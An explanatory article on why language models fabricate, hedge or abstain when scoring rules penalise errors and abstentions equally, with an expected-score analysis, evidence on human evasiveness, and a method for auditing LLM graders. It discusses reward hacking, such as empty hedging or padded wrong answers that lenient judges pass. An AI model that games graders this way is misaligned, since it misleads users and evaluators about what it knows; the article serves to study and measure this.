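# Why language models may hedge when abstaining and fabricating are penalised equally, and how to measure it

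## What hedged answers, abstentions and fabrications are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are regularly asked questions they cannot answer. A model can then abstain by saying that it does not know, fabricate an answer, or hedge by giving a reply so qualified that it is hard to mark wrong. Developers score these replies to train and compare models, and many scoring rules give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. Under such a rule, a hedged answer can score higher than either an abstention or a fabrication if the grader is lenient towards it. This follows from how the marks are assigned, but it is much less certain whether models come to hedge more because of it.

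In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong expansions. ChatGPT replied that it "can stand for different things depending on context" and that one of the most common meanings is "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

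PGGB has at least two correct expansions. The Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership body for people who work in film and television production, uses the abbreviation. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) also uses it for a genomics program, the PanGenome Graph Builder. So ChatGPT's remark about context was true, but it invented the expansion that followed.

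### Five kinds of reply

A model can reply to the question about PGGB in at least five ways. The fabrication below is DeepSeek's reply with "Of course!" removed. The other examples are hypothetical.

1. "PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain." This is a *right answer*: it names a correct candidate and commits to it.
2. "PGGB stands for Perfect Guard Group Buy." This is a *fabrication*: a specific answer stated as fact, for which the model has no good grounds.
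3. "PGGB possibly stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain." This is a *hedged answer*: it names one or more candidates but qualifies them, with words like "possibly" or "often" or by offering A or B.
4. "The meaning of PGGB depends a great deal on the field, and abbreviations of this sort are often ambiguous." This is a *meta-commentary answer*: it talks about the question (its difficulty, context or ambiguity) and neither answers it nor admits ignorance.
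5. "I don't know what PGGB stands for." This is an *abstention*: a plain statement that the model does not know or will not guess, with no candidate answer.

Whether an answer is a fabrication depends on the model's grounds for it, not on whether it is true. A wild guess that happens to match the answer key is still a fabrication, but a grader who only compares replies with the key will count it as correct.

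The first half of ChatGPT's actual reply is meta-commentary, and the second half names a candidate with a light qualification. On the definitions above, the reply is a hedged answer with an invented candidate. Kalai and colleagues class it with the other two replies as a fabrication, with some justification. The phrase "one of the most common meanings" expresses doubt about what PGGB means to this particular user, but not about whether anybody has ever used the expansion. The same reply can therefore contain both hedging and fabrication, and a tally that allows one label per reply will record only one of them.

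Researchers also draw the boundaries differently. Several benchmarks use an LLM judge (a language model that marks other models' replies) to detect abstention, but their instructions to the judge conflict. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around questions that have no good answer, has its judge count a reply as an abstention if it expresses high uncertainty or points out problems in the question. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks about physics in videos, has its judge count "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer and an evasive non-answer as an abstention. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) likewise counts "Most likely red" as an answer. A sufficiently cautious hedged answer could therefore count as an abstention on the first benchmark and as an answer on the other two. Abstention figures may well also include meta-commentary, which could then be mistaken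 for humility.

A request for context ("Which field do you have in mind?") is another borderline case. Kalai and colleagues mention it alongside "I don't know" as something a reliable human assistant would say. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, code a bare request for clarification as an abstention but recommend that evaluations score it as a separate outcome. That seems right because, unlike a general remark about ambiguity, such a request gives the person who asked something to do next.

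Even plain abstentions differ in what a reader can learn from them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examines 44 abstentions by models under different penalties for wrong answers. The model cited a lack of time or effort in 59% of them ("This is taking too long") and called the problem too hard in 23%. It reported a contradiction or similar impasse in its reasoning in only 14%. The stated reasons looked much the same whether the abstention had avoided an error or had given up a question that models under lower penalties often got right. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model's stated reasons for abstaining shouldn't be taken at face value.

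### Useful and empty hedging

A hedge is useful when the reader can judge from it how far to trust the claim. "Probably the Production Guild of Great Britain, I'd say 70%" is useful if such replies are right about 70% of the time. A less specific claim can also be a useful hedge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. His birthday is in autumn, so a model with some grounds for the season but none for the day could have helped the reader more by giving only the season.

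*Empty hedging* is qualification or meta-commentary that does not reflect the model's real uncertainty and gives the reader little to act on. ChatGPT's remark about context is a fair example. It is true of almost any four-letter abbreviation, so it does not help the reader decide whether to trust the expansion "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". A rough test is whether the model would have used the same words if it had been sure of its answer. Applying this test requires many replies to questions with known answers.

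At least one developer, OpenAI, treats empty hedging as a fault. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how its models should behave, calls for straightforward answers without "excessive qualifications" where no valid opposing view exists. In an example where a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the document marks "Yes, of course they should!" as compliant and an opening about "a complex question with many differing perspectives" as a violation. The question is about values rather than facts, but the rejected reply has the same form as a meta-commentary answer.

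*Calibration* is the agreement between how sure a model is, or sounds, and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of weather forecasting, in which it rains on about 70% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone does not make hedging useful, though. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and attaches "I'm about 60% sure" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Useful hedging must also discriminate, meaning that it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Kalai and colleagues give the more extreme example of a model that is always wrong and always declares 0% confidence. It has no calibration error, but many users would still prefer that it abstained.

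Sadi and colleagues measured how well ordinary, unprompted hedging distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each question once in full and once with its main referent removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedging was still a weak sign of error. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more cautious wording than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half, was 0.56, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers when the referent was missing and 22.3% when the question was complete, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

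In the same data, 75.3% of wrong answers were coded as unhedged. Some of these would count as hedged on the definitions above, because the coding scheme groups "likely" and "generally" with plain statements and reserves "hedged" for wording such as "I think" or "might". The prompt also asked for concise replies, which may have led the models to leave out qualifications. The researchers had no access to the models' internal probabilities, so they could compare wording with correctness but not with the models' own uncertainty. Even so, the models in this sample seem to have failed more often by giving wrong answers without a hedge than by being too cautious, which counts against the view that current models hedge everything.

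### How a score shapes what a model writes

A language model starts with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nothing in that text labels statements as true or false. With enough data, a model learns regular patterns such as spelling, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound from this. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should invent answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. Pretraining text also contains guesses, qualified statements and admissions of not knowing, so a pretrained model can produce all three. Later training changes how often each one appears.

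One way to change a language model's behaviour is *reinforcement learning* from a score. The model writes a reply, the reply receives a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In a widely used version, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of replies to one question, and each is scored. The procedure subtracts the group's average from each score, usually divides the result by the spread of the group's scores, and makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely. A reply's effect on training therefore depends on how its score compares with the others in its group. If all the scores in a group are the same, the model learns nothing from that group about which reply to prefer.

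No intention is needed anywhere in this process. If replies that open with a remark about context happen to score slightly better than the alternatives, training will make such openings more common, whether or not the model represents the grader, the score or its own ignorance. To say that a model "prefers" to hedge under some rule is shorthand for a shift in probabilities. (It does not follow that models never reason about how someone will mark them, only that hedging by itself is no evidence that they do.)

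The *grader* is whatever assigns the score. It can be a person, a rule that matches the reply against an answer key, a reward model (a network trained to predict what people would prefer) or, increasingly, an LLM judge. Kalai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort replies to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, into correct, incorrect and no answer. They call this division "deliberately simple" and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess..." too. For now, the grader has to put a hedged answer or a piece of meta-commentary into one of these three categories, none of which was designed for it. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that LLM judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

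Mistakes of that kind allow *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. If a judge tends to pass long answers, training against that judge can produce longer answers that are no more accurate. Empty hedging would also be reward hacking if it spread because graders accepted it. If it spread because the pretraining text was full of cautious prose, it would not be reward hacking, and changing the score might do little to reduce it.

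A score can influence a model without serving as a training reward. Developers keep the versions of a model that do best on benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues observe that scores in practice influence the choice of data, architectures and algorithms, as well as which models go into use. They tested a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers the same question twice, checks whether its two replies agree, and abstains if they do not. On SimpleQA this reduced the errors of all four models tested, but it also lowered accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Accuracy for Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Under scoring that deducts a point for each wrong answer, all four models scored higher with the method than without it, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A team that ranks methods by accuracy alone would therefore reject this one, though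 the experiment does not show that any laboratory has done so.

Choosing between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training, can have the same effect. Suppose two checkpoints know the same amount, but one is vaguer when it is unsure. If the benchmark's judge scores vague replies leniently, the vaguer checkpoint scores higher and goes on to the next stage, even though its training never rewarded vagueness.

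## Working out which kind of answer a scoring rule rewards

A model that is unsure of an answer can commit to its best guess, hedge it, talk around the question or abstain. The average score for each choice depends on the marks for each outcome and on *p*, the model's confidence that its best guess is right. A scoring rule rewards the kind of reply with the highest average score.

### Guessing and abstaining

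Kalai and colleagues made this comparison for guessing and abstaining. They assume a *binary* grader, which scores every reply either 1 or 0, gives every abstention 0 and gives at least one possible reply 1. Suppose a user asks for a stranger's birthday and the model has no information about it. Any date it names has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a guess has an expected score of about 0.003, which is higher than the 0 for "I don't know".

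The general proof starts from a finite set of plausible replies, at least one of which must score 1. The probabilities that the individual replies are right therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one reply has an expected score above 0, which is more than any abstention can score. According to the 2025 preprint of the same work, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, the result also holds for models that search for information before answering, because when the search fails, a guess still has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance.

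If errors and abstentions carry the same penalty, guessing scores better on average than abstaining, whatever the size of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and both errors and abstentions score −1. A guess with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is above −1 whenever p is above zero. Doubling the penalty for both hallucinations and "I don't know" gives the model no reason to stop guessing.

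Results from two OpenAI models show how such a rule affects a ranking. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If a correct answer scores +1 and an error or non-answer scores −1, o4-mini still ranks higher, with an average of −0.59 against −0.68.

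Kalai and colleagues predict from this that models will fabricate, not hedge. They describe bluffs as often "overconfident and specific", like their "September 30" example, but their proof rules out only abstention. "Possibly September 30" isn't an abstention either, and the proof doesn't show whether it would score better or worse than the bare date. They acknowledge that a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question, but they don't analyse these options.

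### How common equal scoring is

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that combine existing tests. The other two were SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields.

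The exception was WildBench, in which LLM judges mark replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with faults such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer, which would encourage guessing more than equal scoring does.

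The survey is good evidence about the best-known public tests in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about training, because developers don't have to use the same rules for their private rewards. There are also exceptions outside the sample, such as a test of social bias in HELM's wider collection, where the correct answer to many questions is that nobody can tell from the information given.

Most of these benchmarks also leave little room for hedging. The preprint's table lists only four of the ten as using a language model to grade replies: WildBench, Humanity's Last Exam and two mathematics sets, Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH. Most of the others rely on multiple-choice answers, exact matches or software tests. A model can't qualify its choice of a multiple-choice option, and a software patch either passes its tests or fails them. Equal scoring is therefore widespread, but the case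 for hedging applies mainly to free-text answers whose grader has some discretion.

### Adding hedged answers to the calculation

What follows is an original extension of the argument to hedged answers, not a published result. It shows what a scoring rule rewards, which may differ from what a trained model does. The marks are as follows:

- A right answer, stated without a hedge, scores 1.
- A wrong answer stated without a hedge scores −c, and so does an abstention.
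- A hedged answer whose candidate is right scores 1 if the grader credits it and −c if not. The *credit rate*, a, is how often the grader credits it.
- A hedged answer whose candidate is wrong scores h if it avoids the penalty and −c if not. The *escape rate*, e, is how often it avoids the penalty.

The mark h might be 0, if a judge gives a middle mark to replies that seem neither right nor wrong. It might also be 1, if the judge mistakes a wrong hedged answer for a right one. The average scores are then:

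- Committing: p − (1 − p)c
- Abstaining: −c
- Hedging: p[a − (1 − a)c] + (1 − p)[eh − (1 − e)c]

Subtracting the first line from the third shows that hedging scores higher than committing when

(1 − p) · e · (h + c) > p · (1 − a) · (1 + c)

The left side is the model's expected gain from hedging, which is the chance that the candidate is wrong, times the chance that the hedged answer escapes the penalty, times the difference between h and the penalty. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance that the candidate is right, times the chance that the grader refuses to credit the hedged answer, times the marks lost. Hedging raises the expected score when the grader is lenient towards wrong hedged answers and doesn't often reject right ones.

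The difference between hedging and abstaining is

p · a · (1 + c) + (1 − p) · e · (h + c)

Neither term can be negative, because an escape by definition scores no worse than the penalty. Hedging therefore never does worse than abstaining, even with a strict grader that lets no wrong answer through, because a hedged answer might still contain the right candidate and earn credit for it. Equal penalties are enough to make abstention the weakest option, and whether hedging or committing scores better then depends on how lenient the grader is.

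### A worked example

Let c = 1, h = 0, a = 0.9 and e = 0.3. Errors and abstentions each lose a point. The grader accepts 90% of hedged answers whose candidate is right, and 30% of those whose candidate is wrong score zero instead of losing a point. These values are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the real ones for each grader.

At p = 0.3, committing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40 and abstaining scores −1. A hedged answer scores 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24 from the cases where its candidate is right and 0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.49 from the cases where it is wrong, a total of −0.25. Hedging therefore scores highest, and with these marks it scores higher than committing at any confidence below 0.6.

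A meta-commentary answer contains no candidate answer, so it can't earn credit for being right, and its score doesn't depend on p. If such answers score 0 half the time and −1 otherwise, they average −0.5. The table compares all four options.

| Confidence (p) | Commit | Hedge | Meta-commentary | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −1 |
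| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |

Below a confidence of about 0.13, the best-scoring reply says nothing about the answer. Between 0.13 and 0.6 it is a hedged answer, and above 0.6 it is a plain one. "I don't know" is never the best choice, and with these numbers it is always the worst.

A model that followed the table exactly would hedge only when its confidence was below 0.6, so readers could learn something from its hedges. They would learn less as the credit rate approached 1. If the grader accepted 99% of right hedged answers instead of 90%, hedging would score higher than committing up to a confidence of about 0.94. The model would then do best to hedge nearly every answer, including those it was fairly sure of, and readers could learn very little from the hedges.

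The example also assumes that the grader catches every wrong answer the model states plainly. Real judges miss some, which makes bluffing more attractive as well. If the grader in the example gave full marks to 10% of unhedged wrong answers, hedging would score higher only below a confidence of about 0.33. An audit that measures only leniency towards hedged answers would therefore overstate the incentive to hedge, so it also needs to measure leniency towards unhedged ones.

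### When hedging gains nothing

Ordinary 0/1 grading has no penalty for wrong answers, so c is 0. If a wrong hedged answer that escapes being marked wrong also scores 0, the left side of the inequality is zero. Hedging can then at best tie with committing, and it scores lower whenever the grader doesn't credit a correct hedged answer.

Under 0/1 grading, hedging therefore raises the expected score only if the grader marks some wrong hedged answers as correct. This need not happen often. If the grader marks 90% of right hedged answers and 15% of wrong ones as correct, hedging scores higher than answering directly when confidence is below 0.6, as in the worked example.

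The two cases match because adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change which reply is best. The only thing that matters about the scores is how far an escape's score lies between those for a wrong answer and a right one. In the worked example, an escape scores 0, halfway between −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, so escaping 30% of the time is worth as much as receiving full credit 15% of the time.

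Raising the equal penalty for abstaining and fabricating can therefore encourage hedging. Suppose the developer raises the penalty from 1 to 3 but the grader still gives vague replies a zero. A zero is now three-quarters of the way from the worst mark to the best, and the confidence below which hedging is worthwhile rises from 0.60 to 0.69. The higher penalty still does not make abstaining more attractive than guessing.

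If a = 1 and e = 0, the grader credits every right candidate and penalises every wrong one, whatever words surround it. Hedging and committing then score the same at every confidence level. Any tendency to do one rather than the other must come from something other than the score, such as cautious phrasing in the pretraining text or later training on what people like to read.

### Answers that list several candidates

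A model can also hedge by naming more than one answer. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 to 1987 and 0.3 to 1988 as the year of some event. Answering "1987 or 1988" instead of "1987" raises the chance of including the right year from 40% to 70%. If the grader penalises every list without the right year, naming both years scores higher, whatever the size of the penalty, as long as the grader credits more than 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, of the lists that do contain the right year.

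A grader may have good reason to give some credit here, because "1987 or 1988" still tells the reader roughly when it happened. But it is hard to decide how many candidates to allow. Each added candidate makes the list more likely to contain the right answer, so a grader that accepts any list containing it will reward longer lists.

Vague answers work in the same way, because a season is a list of about 91 dates. A model with no information about a birthday has a 1 in 4 chance of naming the right season and a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right day. "Sometime in autumn" would therefore score higher on average than "September 30" if the grader credited correct seasons more than about 1.1% of the time. The preprint's prediction that bluffs will be specific depends on the grader giving vague answers almost no credit. That is a reasonable assumption for a rule that checks for an exact date, but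 much less certain for an LLM judge.

### How people answer when direct replies are costly

There is some evidence that people become evasive in comparable situations. In *A Situational Explanation of Discourse* (1986), the psychologists Bavelas, Black and colleagues argued that people give vague or tangential replies because every direct reply would have an unpleasant consequence, rather than because of their character. They reported that all 19 of their earlier experiments supported this idea.

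In one of those experiments, university students imagined being a member of parliament whose constituency was getting a new highway. A reporter asked which of two routes they preferred. Some students learned that both routes had advantages and disadvantages and that voters were equally divided. Others learned that one route was clearly better and that voters favoured it. The students with a clear best route answered plainly, while those facing divided voters gave vague replies that didn't answer the question. The students had time to compose their written replies, so time pressure doesn't explain the difference.

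The researchers then tested the idea on practising politicians at the Liberal Party of Canada's 1984 leadership convention. An interviewer asked delegates whether the Liberals could win the next election under John Turner, the leading candidate. Turner's supporters could say yes. Supporters of his rival, Jean Chrétien, had to either concede a point to Turner or predict defeat for their own party. The interviewer spoke to 38 delegates, but after exclusions and matching by sex and first language, the analysis covered only six supporters of each man.

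One Turner supporter said, "Sure do." A Chrétien supporter replied that the party had a good chance with either man, which answers a different question. Judges rated the replies of Chrétien's supporters as more evasive, with an average of 0.98 on the combined scale against −0.98 for Turner's, a statistically significant difference. Chrétien's supporters also took longer to start speaking, averaging 1.80 seconds compared with 0.75. The two groups' replies were about equally clear. Chrétien's supporters were evasive mainly in withholding their own opinion and not answering the question put to them, so their replies are more like meta-commentary than like an answer with "possibly" in it.

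Twelve replies is a very small sample. Bavelas and colleagues defend it as a more conservative test, but small samples also give unstable estimates, and delegates who chose different candidates may have differed in other ways. The highway experiment gives stronger evidence of cause because the researchers randomly assigned students to the two situations, although its dilemma was imaginary.

An economics experiment gives a closer parallel because it varied whether vague replies were available. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010), pairs of people played a game about contributing to a shared project. One player, the leader, knew whether the project's value was low, middling or high. The leader decided whether to contribute and, in some versions, sent a message about the value. The follower saw the leader's choice and any message, then decided whether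 to contribute.

The middling value was the one leaders had a reason to hide. If both players contributed, each earned 90 points, compared with 40 if neither did. But a follower who knew the value could earn 100 by letting the leader contribute alone, which left the leader with 30. In one version, leaders could send only a precise message, true or false. In another, they could also name several values or send a blank message. Each version had 32 participants, who played 21 rounds with changing partners.

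When messages had to be precise, leaders lied about a middling value more than 70% of the time. Their most common choice, in 43.3% of cases, was to contribute while claiming that the value was high. When leaders could also send vague messages, that choice fell to about 18%, and they sent a vague or blank message in about 40% of cases. The share of precise, true messages stayed at about 28%, so vague messages seem to have replaced lies rather than precise truths.

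The followers were also lenient graders, in the terms used above, because they did little to punish vagueness. Leaders usually stated a high value plainly, so a vague message suggested that the value was only middling. Yet when a leader contributed and sent a blank message, followers contributed 79.2% of the time. They did so 70.8% of the time after "middling or high" and 86.9% of the time after a plain claim that the value was high. Serra-Garcia and colleagues found no significant difference between these rates, but with only four independent groups of players in each version, they could easily have missed one.

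The analogy with language models has limits. Every direct answer had a downside for a Chrétien supporter, whereas a model that commits to an answer has a chance p of full marks. Leaders in the game were hiding a value they knew, but a model often lacks the answer, and its hedge may accurately reflect that.

People and models may also hedge for different reasons. The game didn't fine leaders for lying, so their switch to vague messages suggests that they disliked saying false things. A scoring rule doesn't create that dislike. If the grader penalises every wrong hedged answer and rejects some correct ones, the score favours a confident guess, even where a person who dislikes lying might stay vague.

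## Checking how graders score hedged answers

A developer can measure a grader's credit rate and escape rate before training anything, by giving it replies already known to be right or wrong.

### Running the audit

The check starts with about 200 questions that each have one undisputed answer, preferably similar to those in the training set or benchmark. Each question needs a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Real mistakes by models work better than invented ones, because any grader looks strict if it only has to reject silly answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model attempt each of their maths problems 100 times, then took one right and one wrong solution from those attempts.

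Next, write each answer in several forms that differ only in wording. For the question "In which year did the Eiffel Tower open?" (1889), they could be:

- Plain: "1889", and a wrong version, "1887".
- Hedged: "I think it was 1889, but I'm not sure", and the same sentence with 1887.
- Several candidates: "1889 or 1890", and "1887 or 1890", which leaves out the right year.
- Meta-commentary: "It depends on what counts as opening, and sources treat this differently." This names no year, so it has only one version.
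- Abstention: "I don't know."

Some judges score long answers more leniently, so it helps to add a padded version that puts the wrong year in the middle of a long, otherwise accurate paragraph about the tower. The hedging phrases should also vary, because "I'm not sure" may change a judge's score when "probably" doesn't.

The grader then marks every reply, using the same prompt, model and settings as in the actual evaluation. The invented figures below illustrate possible results for 200 questions.

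| Reply (illustrative figures) | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Plain, wrong | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Hedged, right | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Hedged, wrong | 3% | 27% | 70% |
| Two candidates, one right | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Two candidates, both wrong | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Meta-commentary | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The credit rate here is 90%. The escape rate depends on how the developer turns grades into scores. If "not attempted" and "incorrect" both score zero, the escape rate is 3%, the share of wrong hedged answers that the grader marks correct. If the developer instead penalises plain "I don't know" replies separately and gives all other "not attempted" answers a middle mark, the escape rate is 30%.

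If both grades score zero, hedging earns a higher average mark than a plain answer only when the model's confidence is below about 11%. With a middle mark halfway between wrong and right, that threshold rises to about 74%.

Two hundred questions give the credit rate a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes, but they are too few to measure a small escape rate. Three per cent of 200 is six replies, compared with four for the plain wrong answers, and chance could easily produce that gap. Telling a 3% rate from a 2% rate takes a few thousand wrong answers. Handwritten replies may also differ from what a model writes after training, so the developer should repeat the audit then on a sample of the model's own replies and have people check the marks.

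### SimpleQA's instructions, grade by grade

SimpleQA has unusually detailed grading instructions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave a ChatGPT model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and asked it to assign the reply one of three grades. Most of the examples in the instructions concern the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha.

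A reply is *correct* if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. Hedging makes no difference, so "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct.

A reply is *incorrect* if any statement in it contradicts the reference answer, even if the statement is hedged with a phrase like "it is possible that". For example, "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" is incorrect, even though the reply goes on to recommend checking. A reply is also incorrect if it gives Malia and Sasha as one of three possible pairs, or if it names the right scorer of a football match and then adds a wrong second name after "I think".

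A reply is *not attempted* if it leaves out the reference answer without contradicting it. Both "I don't know" and "I need more context about which Obama you are talking about" fit this definition, so abstentions and meta-commentary get the same grade.

Partial and approximate answers can also be graded "not attempted", with some odd results. Answering only "Malia" is incorrect, but answering "Malia" and expressing uncertainty about the other child is not attempted. If the reference answer is 120k, "100k" is incorrect, while "around 100k" and "more than 50k" are not attempted because they neither confirm nor contradict it. By the same reasoning, "sometime in autumn" would presumably be not attempted if the reference answer is September 30.

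If the judge follows these instructions, a model gains nothing by putting "I think" before a wrong name or by listing alternatives. But it doesn't lose points for hedging a right answer either, so a model that added "but I'm not sure" to every reply would score the same as one that never did.

When a grader can mark answers as "not attempted", a model can avoid an "incorrect" mark by being vague, for example by rounding a wrong number. Whether this improves its score depends on the metric. Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A wrong answer lowers this score more than an unattempted question does, so rounding helps a model that is probably wrong. If the developer uses plain accuracy, rounding gains nothing because unattempted and wrong answers both count as zero.

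Under either score, a vague reply does no better than "I don't know", because both get the same grade. It can do better only if the judge misapplies the instructions or the developer scores plain abstentions separately.

### How reliably judges apply the instructions

Wei and colleagues read 100 replies from each grade and disagreed with the judge on only two of the 300, though they say they made no formal study of the judge. In a less reassuring check, they had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of those answers incorrect, but 15 of the 56 were right. Those 15 are 1.5% of all the answers, but more than a quarter of those the judge rejected.

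For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 cleaner questions and collected replies from several models. To find replies that were hard for the judge to grade, they had it grade each one ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random, and read those on which the ten grades disagreed most.

Hedges and soft refusals were among the recurring grading problems. One question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, and the reference answer was seven. A model replied that the show doesn't give the exact number but makes clear that he had been there "for a very long time". The judge was inconsistent about whether this counted as an attempt. It was also inconsistent about replies that called the information hard to find. Approximate numbers produced disagreement about whether the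 answer was right, so Haas and colleagues gave the judge an explicit range of acceptable values for each question.

The test made the judge's output unusually random, so it shows where the boundary is unclear but not how often the judge errs in normal use. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark built on the same design, reports figures for one such boundary, between "not attempted" and "incorrect". Its judge too readily gave "not attempted" to irrelevant answers, degenerate text and false refusals, which the benchmark counts as incorrect. On replies from one model, the judge agreed with human experts about which of the two grades applied 75.27% of the time. Adding examples of these failures to the prompt raised agreement to 97.58%.

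This error would have left a good deal of evasive text unpenalised if a developer penalised only incorrect answers, but it would not have changed the scores if the developer scored the two grades alike.

### Prompts and graders that leave less room to hedge

A benchmark can also change the prompt a model receives. Epoch AI, an independent research group, runs a version of Google's *SimpleQA Verified* that reports only the share of questions answered correctly, so abstentions and errors both score zero. On 27 August 2026, the group began adding a short message to every question. The message describes the task as a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, says that "an uncertain guess is far more useful to me" than "I don't know", and asks for a single best guess.

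Epoch AI chose the wording by testing nine candidate messages, and the question alone, on 12 models. Without any message, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

That makes sense for a test of what models know, since a model that declines 82% of the time reveals little about its knowledge. It also shows how readily models stop abstaining when told that guessing carries no penalty. But the published rates don't show whether the new answers were plain or hedged. The message asks for one guess, which discourages lists but still allows "possibly 1889". Epoch AI publishes the models' answers in its logs, so someone could count the hedged ones.

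*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) instructs its judge, GPT-5, to mark a reply incorrect if it offers "X or Y" or "maybe X or Y" and any candidate is wrong. "1889 or 1890" therefore scores no better than a wrong year, although it is more useful to a reader. The grading prompt is less explicit than SimpleQA's about a single hedged candidate. It requires the model to give the right answer "clearly", and a judge could decide that "maybe 1889" isn't clear.

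Goloburda and colleagues use different rules for other kinds of question. If a question has several acceptable answers, the model may give any number of them as long as all are right. If the researchers made a question ambiguous on purpose, they count pointing out the ambiguity as correct, but mark the reply wrong if it also commits to an answer. The same meta-commentary can therefore be the best reply to one question and a failure on another, so a single grading rule would misgrade some replies.

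The researchers' judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of replies, depending on the type of question. However, they had told the models to answer in one short sentence, so the sample probably contained few elaborate hedges. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence of how the judge would score long, qualified replies.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a more permissive grader. Its judge must ignore "linguistic cues" and mark a reply correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the right answer. Ignoring the cues should keep right answers from being marked wrong for hedging. But under a generous reading of "covers", a model could score higher by being less specific, because "1889 or 1890" arguably covers 1889, and so does "the late nineteenth century".

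### How LLM judges react to uncertainty words

Even when instructions are clear, a judge may respond to the tone of an answer as well as its content. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER to test this. Its main part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong. The researchers used GPT-4o to add common expressions of certainty or uncertainty, such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but", and had people check the results. The judges saw a reference answer with each one, so the added words should have made no difference.

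Most of the five judges marked right answers less accurately when the answers sounded uncertain. GPT-4o correctly marked 92.7% of GPT-4's right answers when they were worded neutrally, but 73.7% when they sounded uncertain. For Llama-3-8B, the smallest judge, the figure fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. For the larger Llama-3-70B, it fell by only three points.

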